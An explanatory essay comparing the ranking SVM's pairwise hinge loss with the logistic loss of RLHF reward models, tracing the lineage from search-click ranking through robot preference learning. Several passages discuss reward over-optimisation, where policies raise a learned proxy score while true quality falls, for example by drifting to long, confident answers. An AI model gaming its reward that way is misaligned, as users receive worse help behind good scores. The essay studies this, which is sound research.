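# Pairwise hinge-loss ranking and reward models: what the ranking SVM passed on, and whether over-optimisation came with it

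## What do ranking search results and training a reward model have in common?

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that deals with putting items in order. The standard case is web search, where a search engine gives every candidate page a score for the query, sorts the pages by score and shows the top of the list. Engineers can write the scoring formula by hand or have a program learn it from examples. The ranking SVM, which dates from 2002, takes the second approach. It adapts the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of examples with as wide a margin as possible.

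A reward model does a similar job for a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Developers use the score to pick good answers or to train the language model to write answers that score well. When the score comes from human judgments, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

An example from each task shows how similar they are. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002), which introduced the ranking SVM, describes a user who searched for "support vector machine". The first three results were a site about kernel machines, a page titled "Support Vector Machine" and the page of a program called SVM-Light. The user clicked on the first and the third. If people read results from top to bottom, this user must have seen the second result and skipped it, so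 the third probably looked more relevant than the second. The click on the first result doesn't show that it looked more relevant than the others, because the user may not have seen them yet.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. One prompt was a post from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a first date at the beach. It had three summaries: the poster's own, one from a language model trained to imitate human summaries, and one from a model trained further with a reward model. A labeller reads a post with two summaries and picks the better one. If the labeller prefers the third summary to the second, the resulting record has the same form as the one from the search log: for this input, item 3 is preferred to item 2.

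Such a record is a comparison: it states that someone preferred one of two items to the other for the same query or prompt. Write r(x, y) for the score of item y, where x is the query or prompt. The score gap of a comparison is then

score gap = r(x, preferred item) − r(x, other item).

The gap is positive when the score agrees with the person and negative when it misorders the pair. Both methods aim for a score that makes the gaps positive on the training comparisons and, ideally, on new ones. They compute the score in quite different ways. The basic ranking SVM adds up weighted features of the match between query and page, such as the number of words they share. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

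### Why people compare instead of rating

Joachims had little choice but to learn from comparisons, because clicks do not contain ratings. In earlier data from LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages, three ranking methods of clearly different quality drew clicks at almost the same average position (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04) over roughly 1,400 queries each. Users apparently clicked on whatever looked best among the first ten or so links, even if it was bad. A click is therefore evidence of how a page compares with its neighbours, but reveals very little about the quality of the page on its own.

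Direct comparisons from paid labellers can be more accurate than comparisons made by sorting their ratings, even though ratings seem to carry at least as much information. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers entered numbers and others chose between pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into pairs and counted errors in both groups the same way. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted ratings 46%. The relevance of image-search results has no true answer, so there the researchers measured how often workers disagreed, which was 22% for comparisons and 27% for ratings. The relevance task also took a median of 105 seconds with comparisons and 185 with ratings. Comparisons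 had the lower rate of error or disagreement in all seven experiments, so people evidently do not compare two things by rating each and then subtracting. The difference was small for product taglines, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for ratings.

However, a single comparison yields only one bit, whereas a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues showed that comparisons recover the items' underlying qualities with less error than ratings only if the comparisons are sufficiently less noisy.

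In a more recent study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. The experts also agreed more on the order when comparing, with agreement of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.697 for ratings. But they compared paintings only within categories, so the researchers needed the ratings to put landscapes and figure paintings on a common scale.

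Training on relative judgments is common practice in RLHF, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many labelling forms ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers often discard that detail before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

### Only differences between scores can be learned

To turn comparisons into scores, one needs some assumption about how the two are related. The usual one for reward models is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every item has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one item depends on the difference:

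P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two items have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The model thus allows for labellers who disagree or make mistakes.

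Suppose the three summaries of the beach post have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same gaps and therefore the same probabilities, so the two sets could not be told apart by any number of comparisons. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The ranking SVM has the same limitation, because a feature that depends only on the query, such as the query's length, cancels when one page's score is subtracted from another's.

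Within a single query or prompt, adding 100 to every score changes neither the order of the search results nor the choice of the best summary, so researchers pick a zero point that suits them. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the average score of answers from the model they started from to 0.

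This matters once someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to select the best answers from a large mixed dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of a separate set of answers to the same prompt. The subtraction did not change the order of answers within any prompt. Yet the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the original scores held useful information about differences between prompts, even in the three models trained on comparisons. It is hard to know how far to rely on that information, because a loss that depends only on score gaps within a prompt does nothing to encourage or preserve it.

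### Losses that stand in for misordered pairs

Ideally, training would directly minimise the number of misordered pairs. This means using the misordering loss, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 for each pair the score orders wrongly and 0 for each pair it orders correctly. But this loss is a step function, so a small change in the score usually leaves it unchanged and gives no indication of how to improve the score. Joachims noted that even when the score is a simple weighted sum, finding the weights that misorder the fewest pairs is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

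The way out is a surrogate loss, a loss that is easy to minimise and takes the place of the quantity one cares about. The ranking SVM uses the hinge loss, to which it adds a penalty on large weights:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − score gap).

Reward models usually use the logistic loss:

logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−score gap)).

The logistic loss follows from the Bradley–Terry model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's preference, so minimising it finds the scores that make the observed preferences most likely. The hinge loss has no such probabilistic interpretation. Its justification is that it is never lower than the misordering loss, so a low total hinge loss guarantees few misordered pairs in the training data.

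| Score gap | Misordering loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

(A gap of 0 counts as an error here, because the score has failed to put the preferred item ahead. The logistic loss dips below the misordering loss at that point, but dividing it by log 2 is enough to keep it on or above the step everywhere.)

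Both surrogates fall as the gap grows from −1 to 1, and both penalise a badly misordered pair more than a narrowly misordered one. Beyond a gap of 1, the hinge loss is exactly zero, and the comparison stops influencing the score. The logistic loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a comparison that the model already gets right still pushes the two scores a little further apart. At a gap of 3, this push is about a tenth as strong as at a gap of 0. Because the two losses treat misordered pairs in much the same way, any argument that one is safer than the other has to start from how they treat pairs with a gap above 1.

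### What happens to the score afterwards

A search engine applies its learned score to pages that already exist, but a reward model's score can also be used to optimise the model that writes the answers. That model is called the policy, π(y | x), and it gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x. The policy before optimisation is called the reference policy, π_ref(y | x).

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy as it is. In best-of-N, one draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score:

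best-of-N answer = the yᵢ among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, yᵢ).

With the beach post and N = 3, that means generating three summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the same summary is kept whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, by making answers with high scores more probable. Developers normally restrain it with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

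KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π.

It is 0 when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy chose each of three summaries a third of the time and the optimised policy always chose the same one, the divergence would be log 3, or about 1.1. Best-of-N also moves the distribution of answers, by an amount that Gao and colleagues calculate as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 0.6 for N = 4 and still only 5.9 for N = 1,000. KL-regularised reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

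average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the number β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

In this setting the size of the score gap matters as well as its sign. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best possible policy implies that optimisation multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(score gap / β). With β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a gap of 3 by about 20. Two reward models that order every pair identically can therefore produce different policies.

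All of this assumes that a higher score means a better answer. To check this, researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the learned score they optimise, from the gold reward, the score they treat as the truth in an experiment. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a large reward model to provide the gold reward and to label comparisons in place of people, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels.

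Over-optimisation happens when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. For instance, a policy might drift towards long, confident answers that score higher but help people less.

Whether reward models inherited over-optimisation from pairwise ranking involves two questions. The first is whether a surrogate loss such as the hinge or the logistic captures the order that people prefer. The second is whether, if it does, the learned order still matches their preferences after optimisation. A good answer to the first does not settle the second, because the comparisons cover only the answers that labellers saw, and optimisation can lead the policy to answers quite unlike them.

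## How does the ranking SVM turn ordered search results into a margin classifier?

The ranking SVM is the easiest place to examine whether a surrogate loss captures the order people prefer, because its score is a weighted sum of features and we can follow every step from the clicks to the weights. Joachims began with a log of queries, result lists and clicks. He chose a measure of how closely two rankings agree, then replaced the problem of maximising it with a more tractable one. After one rearrangement, the new problem is equivalent to training an ordinary support vector machine to classify differences between pages' features.

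### From clicks to comparisons

The user who searched for "support vector machine" clicked on the first, third and seventh results. Joachims proposed treating a clicked result as more relevant than every unclicked result above it. The third result therefore counts as more relevant than the second, and the seventh as more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, which gives five comparisons. The rule doesn't compare clicked results with each other, and it leaves out the results below the seventh because the user may never have looked at them.

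The click rule assumes that people read from the top and that the titles and extracts on the results page tell them enough to choose. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) tested this. An eye-tracking study of 36 students using Google had already shown that people usually scan the results in order and look at about one result below any they click. For a further 16 participants, five judges ranked the pages from each search by relevance. The rule's comparisons agreed with the judges 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two judges who both had a preference agreed with each other 86.4% of the time, so clicks come fairly close to explicit judgments. The rule also partly avoids the bias towards high positions, because the link it prefers is always the lower of the two on the page. But about one comparison in five disagreed with the judges, so a learning method has to cope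 with comparisons that contradict each other.

### Kendall's tau

Joachims decided against ranking pages with a classifier trained to separate relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Nearly all pages are irrelevant to any given query, so such a classifier can usually achieve the highest accuracy by calling every page irrelevant, which does not help to order them. Clicks also do not supply the labels needed to train it.

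Joachims instead compared the search engine's ranking with a target ranking, the order that an ideal search engine would produce, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of pages. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same page ahead, and discordant, or misordered, if they do not. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q) = 1 − 2Q / (P + Q).

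Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the target order of five pages is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the search engine returns 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Of the ten pairs, the engine misorders three: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Tau is then 1 − 2 × 3/10 = 0.4. The number of pairs depends only on the number of pages, so raising tau for a query means misordering fewer pairs. The aim of learning is to maximise the average tau over future queries.

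Search researchers more often used a measure called average precision. To calculate it, one goes to each relevant page in the list, works out what fraction of the results down to that point are relevant, and averages these fractions. Joachims proved that a small number of misordered pairs guarantees a minimum level of average precision. With R relevant pages,

average precision ≥ (√1 + √2 + … + √R)² / [R · (Q + R(R + 1)/2)].

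For a query with two relevant pages, a search engine might put them second and third. One irrelevant page is then ahead of both, which makes two misordered pairs. The average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, about as low as the formula allows. If the engine instead puts them first and fourth, two irrelevant pages are ahead of one relevant page. This also makes two misordered pairs, but the average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. The list with a relevant page at the top scores higher, so the number of misordered pairs sets a lower bound on average precision but doesn't determine it.

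### Why nobody minimises misordered pairs directly

Write φ(q, d) for the feature vector, the list of numbers that describes the match between a query q and a page d. The score is its dot product with a weight vector w:

r(q, d) = w · φ(q, d).

The weights define a direction. Sorting pages by score means projecting them onto a line in that direction and reading off their order, so turning the line can change the order. Each comparison requires the preferred page to land further along the line than the other. Minimising misordered pairs means finding the direction that meets as many of these requirements as possible.

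If some direction satisfies every comparison, linear programming finds one quickly. The problem becomes difficult when the comparisons conflict and some have to be given up. *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) studied the equivalent problem for classifiers, which is to find the plane that separates positive from negative examples with the fewest errors. It showed that deciding whether a plane with at most k errors exists is NP-complete, even for planes through the origin, which is the case that matters for ranking.

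Even a nearly optimal plane is hard to find. Höffgen and colleagues showed that, for planes in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error count within any constant multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing as few elements as possible so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. They translated each instance of this problem into a set of labelled points so that the errors of a good plane can be used to choose the elements. A fast way of finding good planes would therefore solve the original problem too. These are worst-case results, and a particular click log might be easier, but they rule out an efficient general method for data with conflicting comparisons, which click logs contain.

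### Slack variables and the margin

Joachims dealt with the conflict in the same way as ordinary support vector machines do. The preferred page must now lead by at least 1, instead of merely being ahead, but each comparison may fall short of that lead by some amount ξ, known as its slack. The slack adds to the cost. The full problem is to

minimise ½ w · w + C Σ ξᵢⱼₖ

subject to the following constraints, for every comparison in which page dᵢ beats page dⱼ for query qₖ:

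w · φ(qₖ, dᵢ) ≥ w · φ(qₖ, dⱼ) + 1 − ξᵢⱼₖ, and ξᵢⱼₖ ≥ 0.

The smallest slack that satisfies a constraint is the hinge loss of that comparison. This is at least 1 for a misordered pair, so the total slack is at least the number of misordered pairs. It can be much larger, because a misordered pair with a gap of −4 has a slack of 5, and even a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.5 has a slack of 0.5.

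Without the term ½ w · w, the required lead of 1 would have no meaning, because multiplying all the weights by 10 would make every gap ten times as large without changing the order of the pages. The term penalises large weights, so the lead has to come from a direction in which the pages are well separated. When no comparison needs slack, the closest pair of compared pages lies at least 1/‖w‖ apart along the line, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This distance is the margin, and shorter weight vectors give wider margins.

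The constant C controls how heavily the objective penalises slack. A high value makes the solution follow the comparisons closely, while a low value favours a wide margin even if more comparisons fall short of it. The objective is convex, unlike the count of misordered pairs, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### Subtracting one page from another

Both page scores in the constraint use the same weights. Moving them to the same side gives

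w · [φ(qₖ, dᵢ) − φ(qₖ, dⱼ)] ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼₖ.

The square brackets now hold a single vector, the difference between the two pages' features. The inequality is the one a support vector machine uses for a positive training example, so each comparison has become one example for a classifier. All the examples are positive. Reversing each subtraction would create negative ones, but Li (2011) points out in *A Short Introduction to Learning to Rank* that these are redundant. The separating plane passes through the origin because the constant that shifts the plane in an ordinary classifier would cancel in the subtraction.

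Li also writes the problem without constraints:

minimise Σ max(0, 1 − w · difference) + λ w · w, where λ = 1/(2C).

Since w · difference is the score gap, the first term is the pairwise hinge loss.

Suppose a query has three pages with two features each, and the target order is (3, 1), then (1, 2), then (0, 0). The three pairwise comparisons give three difference vectors. The hard-margin solution, which allows no slack, is w = (0.6, 0.2).

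| Comparison | Difference vector | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| First page over second | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Second page over third | (1, 2) | 1 |
| First page over third | (3, 1) | 2 |

The pages score 2, 1 and 0. Only the two comparisons between neighbouring pages bind, meaning their gaps equal the required minimum of 1. The first and third pages have a gap of 2, because gaps add up along the order, so removing their comparison would not change the weights. The solution is a combination of the two binding vectors: 0.2 · (2, −1) + 0.2 · (1, 2) = (0.6, 0.2).

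The learned weights are always a weighted sum of difference vectors, and a comparison with a gap above 1 contributes nothing to the sum. This form also allows the use of kernels, functions that replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, so scores need not be simple weighted sums of the features. Joachims described this extension but trained without it.

If we allow slack in the same example and set C = 0.1, the best weights are (0.3, 0.1) and the scores shrink to 1, 0.5 and 0. The order stays the same, but both comparisons between neighbours now have a slack of 0.5, because with C this small, widening the margin lowers the objective by more than the slack raises it.

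If C is at least 0.2 and a second user prefers the third page to the second, the best weights become (0.4, −0.2) and the scores are 1, 0 and 0. The two contradictory comparisons need a total slack of 2 whether the pages tie or one leads the other by 1, so the penalty on large weights favours the tie. A tie satisfies neither user, whereas either strict order would satisfy one of them. The solution with the least slack and shortest weights therefore has more errors than necessary, even with only three pages. Consistency theory studies how far such discrepancies persist with unlimited data.

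Once training is over, the pairs have done their job, and ranking the pages for a new query takes only one score per page.

### An earlier version for graded documents

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer had already used the reduction to difference vectors in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), three years before Joachims's 2002 paper. They used it to predict grades on an ordered scale, such as irrelevant, partially relevant and relevant. They proved that counting inversions in a graded training set is the same, up to a constant factor, as counting a classifier's errors on pairs, and then derived the same constraints as Joachims, including the slack variables. Li and others call this earlier method "ranking SVM" and credit it to them, and Joachims called it the closest existing algorithm to his own.

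The two versions differ in which items they compare. Ordinal regression places every item on one common scale, so any two items with different grades form a pair. Herbrich and colleagues then added thresholds to the scale, each halfway between the closest items of two neighbouring grades, so that a new item receives a grade as well as a score. The ranking SVM compares pages only within a query and assigns no grades. As Joachims noted, two pages with identical features can therefore rank very differently for different queries. A page that matches its query moderately well might rank first if the query is obscure and fortieth if it is popular.

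Herbrich and colleagues also explained why a margin and a single score help. If the learned score orders every training pair correctly, a wider margin lowers their upper bound on the chance of misordering a new pair. They observed that the best possible classifier of pairs can be circular, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranked list can satisfy. Giving each item one number prevents such circles, but it misrepresents any preferences that really are circular.

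Their tests were small. In a simulation with five grades and training sets of 5 to 45 points, the pairwise method learned the order faster than a classifier that treated the grades as unrelated classes, and about as fast as a support vector method that predicted the grade as a number. On OHSUMED, a collection of medical abstracts with relevance judgments, they trained on 6 to 24 of the 107 documents for one query, and the pairwise method again ordered the rest better than the classifier. A search engine needs weights learned from some queries to work for others, which they could not show with only one query.

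### The search engine experiments

Joachims tested this with a working search engine called Striver. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and HotBot, pooled the top 100 links from each, ranked the pool by its own score and displayed the top 50. The features included 38 for how the five engines had ranked a page and three for how well the query matched the page's title and URL. About 20,000 others covered details such as the URL's length and domain.

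Clicks alone would have been a poor basis for training, because every comparison from the click rule puts a lower link ahead of a higher one, and a score that reversed each list would satisfy all of them. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 comparisons that ranked it above pages picked at random from the pool. These did not come from users, but he expected most of them to hold in an ideal ranking. They were meant to stabilise the result and keep the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones. Users click on links near the top of a list, while a random page from the pool usually comes from further down, so most of the added comparisons agree with the original rankings.

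The added comparisons far outnumbered the real ones. Three clicks on the "support vector machine" query would give 5 comparisons from the rule and 150 from the random draws. The added comparisons did not completely outweigh the real ones, because a comparison adds nothing to the hinge loss once the clicked page scores at least 1 higher than the other page. In effect, the random comparisons kept the learned ranking near a trusted starting point, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near the reference policy. But they constrained the score while it was being learned, whereas a KL penalty constrains the policy later optimised against that score.

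#### Offline: predicting held-out comparisons

For the first experiment, Joachims used Striver, which displayed merged results from Google and MSNSearch, for all personal searches during October 2001. This produced 112 queries with at least one click. He repeatedly split them at random into training and test queries and measured the share of test comparisons that the learned score got wrong. The error fell to about 10% as the number of training queries grew to 80. The rankings of Google and MSNSearch got substantially more of the comparisons wrong.

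This contrast exaggerates the advantage over the two engines. The merged display kept each engine's order, so when a user skipped one Google link and clicked on a lower one, the resulting comparison usually contradicted Google's ranking by construction. Joachims also reported a single error rate for all comparisons, without separating those based on clicks and the added ones, which are probably easier to get right. The experiment did show that clicks follow patterns that carry over from some queries to others. Joachims claimed no more than this, and ran a second experiment to test whether the learned ranking was better for users.

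#### Online: winning clicks from other rankings

From 31 October 2001, about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. By 20 November they had produced 260 training queries with at least one click. Joachims trained a ranking SVM on these queries and, until 2 December, compared it with Google, MSNSearch and Toprank. Toprank combined the five engines without learning. It listed every page that any engine had ranked first, then every page that any had ranked second, and so on.

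To make the comparison fair, Striver merged the learned ranking and a competing ranking into a single list. At any depth, a user reading from the top had seen nearly the same number of links from each, and nothing on the page showed which ranking a link came from. If users had no preference, they should have clicked about equally often on links from both.

| Learned ranking against | More clicks for learned | Fewer clicks for learned | Equal clicks | No clicks | All queries |
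|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

The learned ranking won all three contests by a statistically significant margin, though against Google the queries without a winner outnumbered its wins. Striver's features included Google's own ranking, so part of its advantage over Google could have come from combining five engines. Toprank combined the same five and still lost, by 21 queries to 9, which suggests that learning from clicks also helped.

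The learned weights also look sensible. The largest positive weights were 0.60 for the match between the query and the words in the page's title, and 0.48 for a place in Google's top ten. Pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, gained 0.22, as one might expect when the users are computer scientists. Pages that no engine had ranked first lost 0.38.

That preference for CiteSeer reflects how narrow the test was. The users were a small group with similar interests, and Joachims saw the result as an argument for tailoring search to such groups rather than as proof that the method would improve search for everyone. The test also covered only one round of learning, in which Joachims trained the score on clicks from lists that other rankings had produced and did not retrain it on clicks from its own lists. The experiment therefore supports using pairwise hinge loss to improve on existing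 rankings, but offers no evidence about what happens when the same score is optimised much further.

### What the objective leaves out

The ranking SVM was designed to capture relative order within a query, and it weights all comparisons equally. Swapping the first two results adds no more loss than swapping the last two if the score gaps are the same. This is a serious omission for a search engine, since people mostly look at the top of the list.

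Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, compared the standard ranking SVM with a modified version on an OHSUMED query about T-cell lymphoma with autoimmune symptoms. The standard version ranked a possibly relevant document first, ahead of two definitely relevant ones. The modified version ranked a definitely relevant document first and made its mistakes lower down. Each method misordered two pairs among its top five documents, but the standard method scored 0.33 on NDCG@1, which depends only on the grade of the first result, while the modified one scored 1.0.

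Treating all pairs alike can also fit the weights mainly to distinctions near the bottom of the list. In OHSUMED, 11,303 of the 16,140 judged documents were irrelevant and only 2,252 were definitely relevant. Cao and colleagues plotted two of the queries and found that the ranking SVM's weights were close to those that best separated possibly relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Pairs of definitely and possibly relevant documents had less influence because there were fewer of them.

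Queries with many pairs gain influence for the same reason. In Li's example, one query has seven graded documents and yields 14 pairs, while another has ten and yields 31. The second query has more than twice the influence on the weights, even though evaluations normally count all queries equally, as does Joachims' stated goal, the average tau over queries. The sum of slacks therefore departs from that goal whenever some queries supply more pairs than others.

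A fairly simple remedy for both problems is to multiply each comparison's hinge loss by a weight. Cao and colleagues used the product of two weights. To set the first, they swapped documents of two different grades in perfect rankings and measured the average fall in NDCG@1. Pairs of grades with a larger fall received a higher weight. The second weight was larger for queries with fewer pairs. On OHSUMED, the modified method beat the standard ranking SVM on every measure they reported, and the improvement in NDCG@1 was statistically significant (p = 0.039). It also did better on 2,198 queries from a commercial search engine, but the query weight made little difference there because most queries had fewer than 100 pairs.

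Other methods do not split rankings into separate pairs. SVM MAP, which Li describes, applies the hinge loss to whole rankings. It requires a perfect ranking to outscore any other by a margin that grows with the other ranking's loss of average precision, so mistakes near the top of the list require a wider margin than mistakes near the bottom. These changes matter only because some errors always remain, and the plain pairwise loss does not penalise harmful errors more than harmless ones.

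## How did the pairwise objective reach reward models, and what changed on the way?

By 2011, roboticists were already using a ranking SVM much as developers now use a reward model. They learned a score from an expert's comparisons, then searched for behaviour that scored well. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. An expert can't easily know how each robot should behave for the swarm to do its job, and so can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the task, but can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

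In Akrour and colleagues' method, the robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, a program fitted a score to the rankings, and the robot searched for a new policy that scored well. These steps then repeated. To describe a policy, the program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the fraction of time spent in each. The score was a weighted sum of these fractions. The researchers found the weights by solving the ranking SVM's problem, with the same slack variables and required lead of 1, but they ranked policies instead of web pages. They used Joachims's software, SVMrank.

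In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after demonstrating 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when it relied on the expert's preferences without a learned score. The expert was a fixed rule that ranked policies higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

So people were optimising policies against a ranking SVM's score well before modern reward models. Two features of the method affected how far the robot could over-optimise the score. The search gave a bonus to policies unlike those already demonstrated, roughly the opposite of a KL penalty. However, the expert judged each newly chosen policy before the next search, so behaviour that had looked promising could then count for less in the score.

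*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the same optimisation problem, now called "standard preference learning", but changed how the robot chose its next demonstration. The robot considered the range of weight vectors that agreed with the expert's rankings, rather than only the one with the widest margin. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment.

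### From the margin to the Bradley–Terry model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as *APRIL* and a 2014 successor. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and applied the approach to Atari games and more complex simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

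Christiano and colleagues also changed the loss. They added up the predicted rewards within each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry model, instead of requiring the preferred clip to lead by a margin. They likened the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper but no work on search ranking. The procedure therefore comes from the ranking SVM through Akrour and colleagues, while the loss comes from a statistical model 50 years older than Joachims's paper. Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, none of which was a hinge loss, so their results cannot show whether the new loss was an improvement.

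"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for human error. Even when one clip is obviously better, a tired or careless person sometimes picks the other, so the paper assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss on one comparison never exceeds 3.0. For a score gap of −10, the hinge loss is 11 and the ordinary logistic loss is 10, so a single mistaken answer can have much more influence on either. The loss that later became standard for reward models omits this adjustment.

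Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy was learning. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

Stiennon and colleagues brought the method closer to search ranking again by comparing summaries only within a post, just as Joachims compared pages only within a query. The earlier work on robots and game players had no equivalent of a query, because each score covered a single task and the clips people compared generally began from different situations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the connection to ranking, writing that their reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank" and citing Joachims's 2002 paper as an application to clicks. They still used the logistic loss, and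 two of their co-authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2017 paper. Unlike the 2017 project, they collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches, so people checked the policy's new behaviour less often.

Later accounts do not always mention search. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert derives the standard loss from the Bradley–Terry model. None of the chapter's 49 references is on search ranking.

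### What corresponds to what

| Ranking SVM | Reward model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompt | Little: both methods compare items only within one input |
| Search result | Answer | A policy writes the answers and can learn to write different ones |
| Feature vector | Language model's hidden representation | Training usually changes the features as well as their weights |
| Weight vector | Linear head | Little: both turn a list of numbers into one score |
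| Clicks | Labellers' choices | Labellers see both items and have to choose |
| Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Comparisons with a large score gap keep some influence |
| Penalty on large weights | Often just a short training run | Nothing in the basic loss limits the size of the scores |

The hidden representation is a list of numbers that the language model computes as it reads the prompt and answer. A reward model usually takes the list at the end of the answer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. This final layer is the linear head. With h(x, y) for the hidden representation and u for the head's weights,

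score gap = u · [h(x, preferred answer) − h(x, other answer)].

The term in brackets is again a difference vector. Freezing the language model, training only the head, and replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss and a penalty on u would produce a ranking SVM whose features come from a language model. Some real reward models are close to this. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that reward models with a frozen language model have performed competitively.

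How a reward model computes its score can affect what it learns, even when the loss stays the same. Razin and colleagues compared models that have a head with models whose score comes from the probability that the language model gives to the answer, as in direct alignment. They trained both kinds on the same data with the same loss to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both ordered the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the models with a head still ordered every pair correctly, but the others ordered only about 2% correctly. The difference was much smaller on realistic data, and the models without a head did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

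Labellers' rankings, like clicks, can produce many more comparisons for one prompt or query than for another. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36, so a prompt with nine answers would have had six times the influence of one with four. Lambert explains that the comparisons from one prompt are also highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together with comparisons from other prompts. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over each prompt's comparisons. Cao and colleagues had used query weights to deal with the same imbalance in search.

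### When the two losses lead to the same ranking

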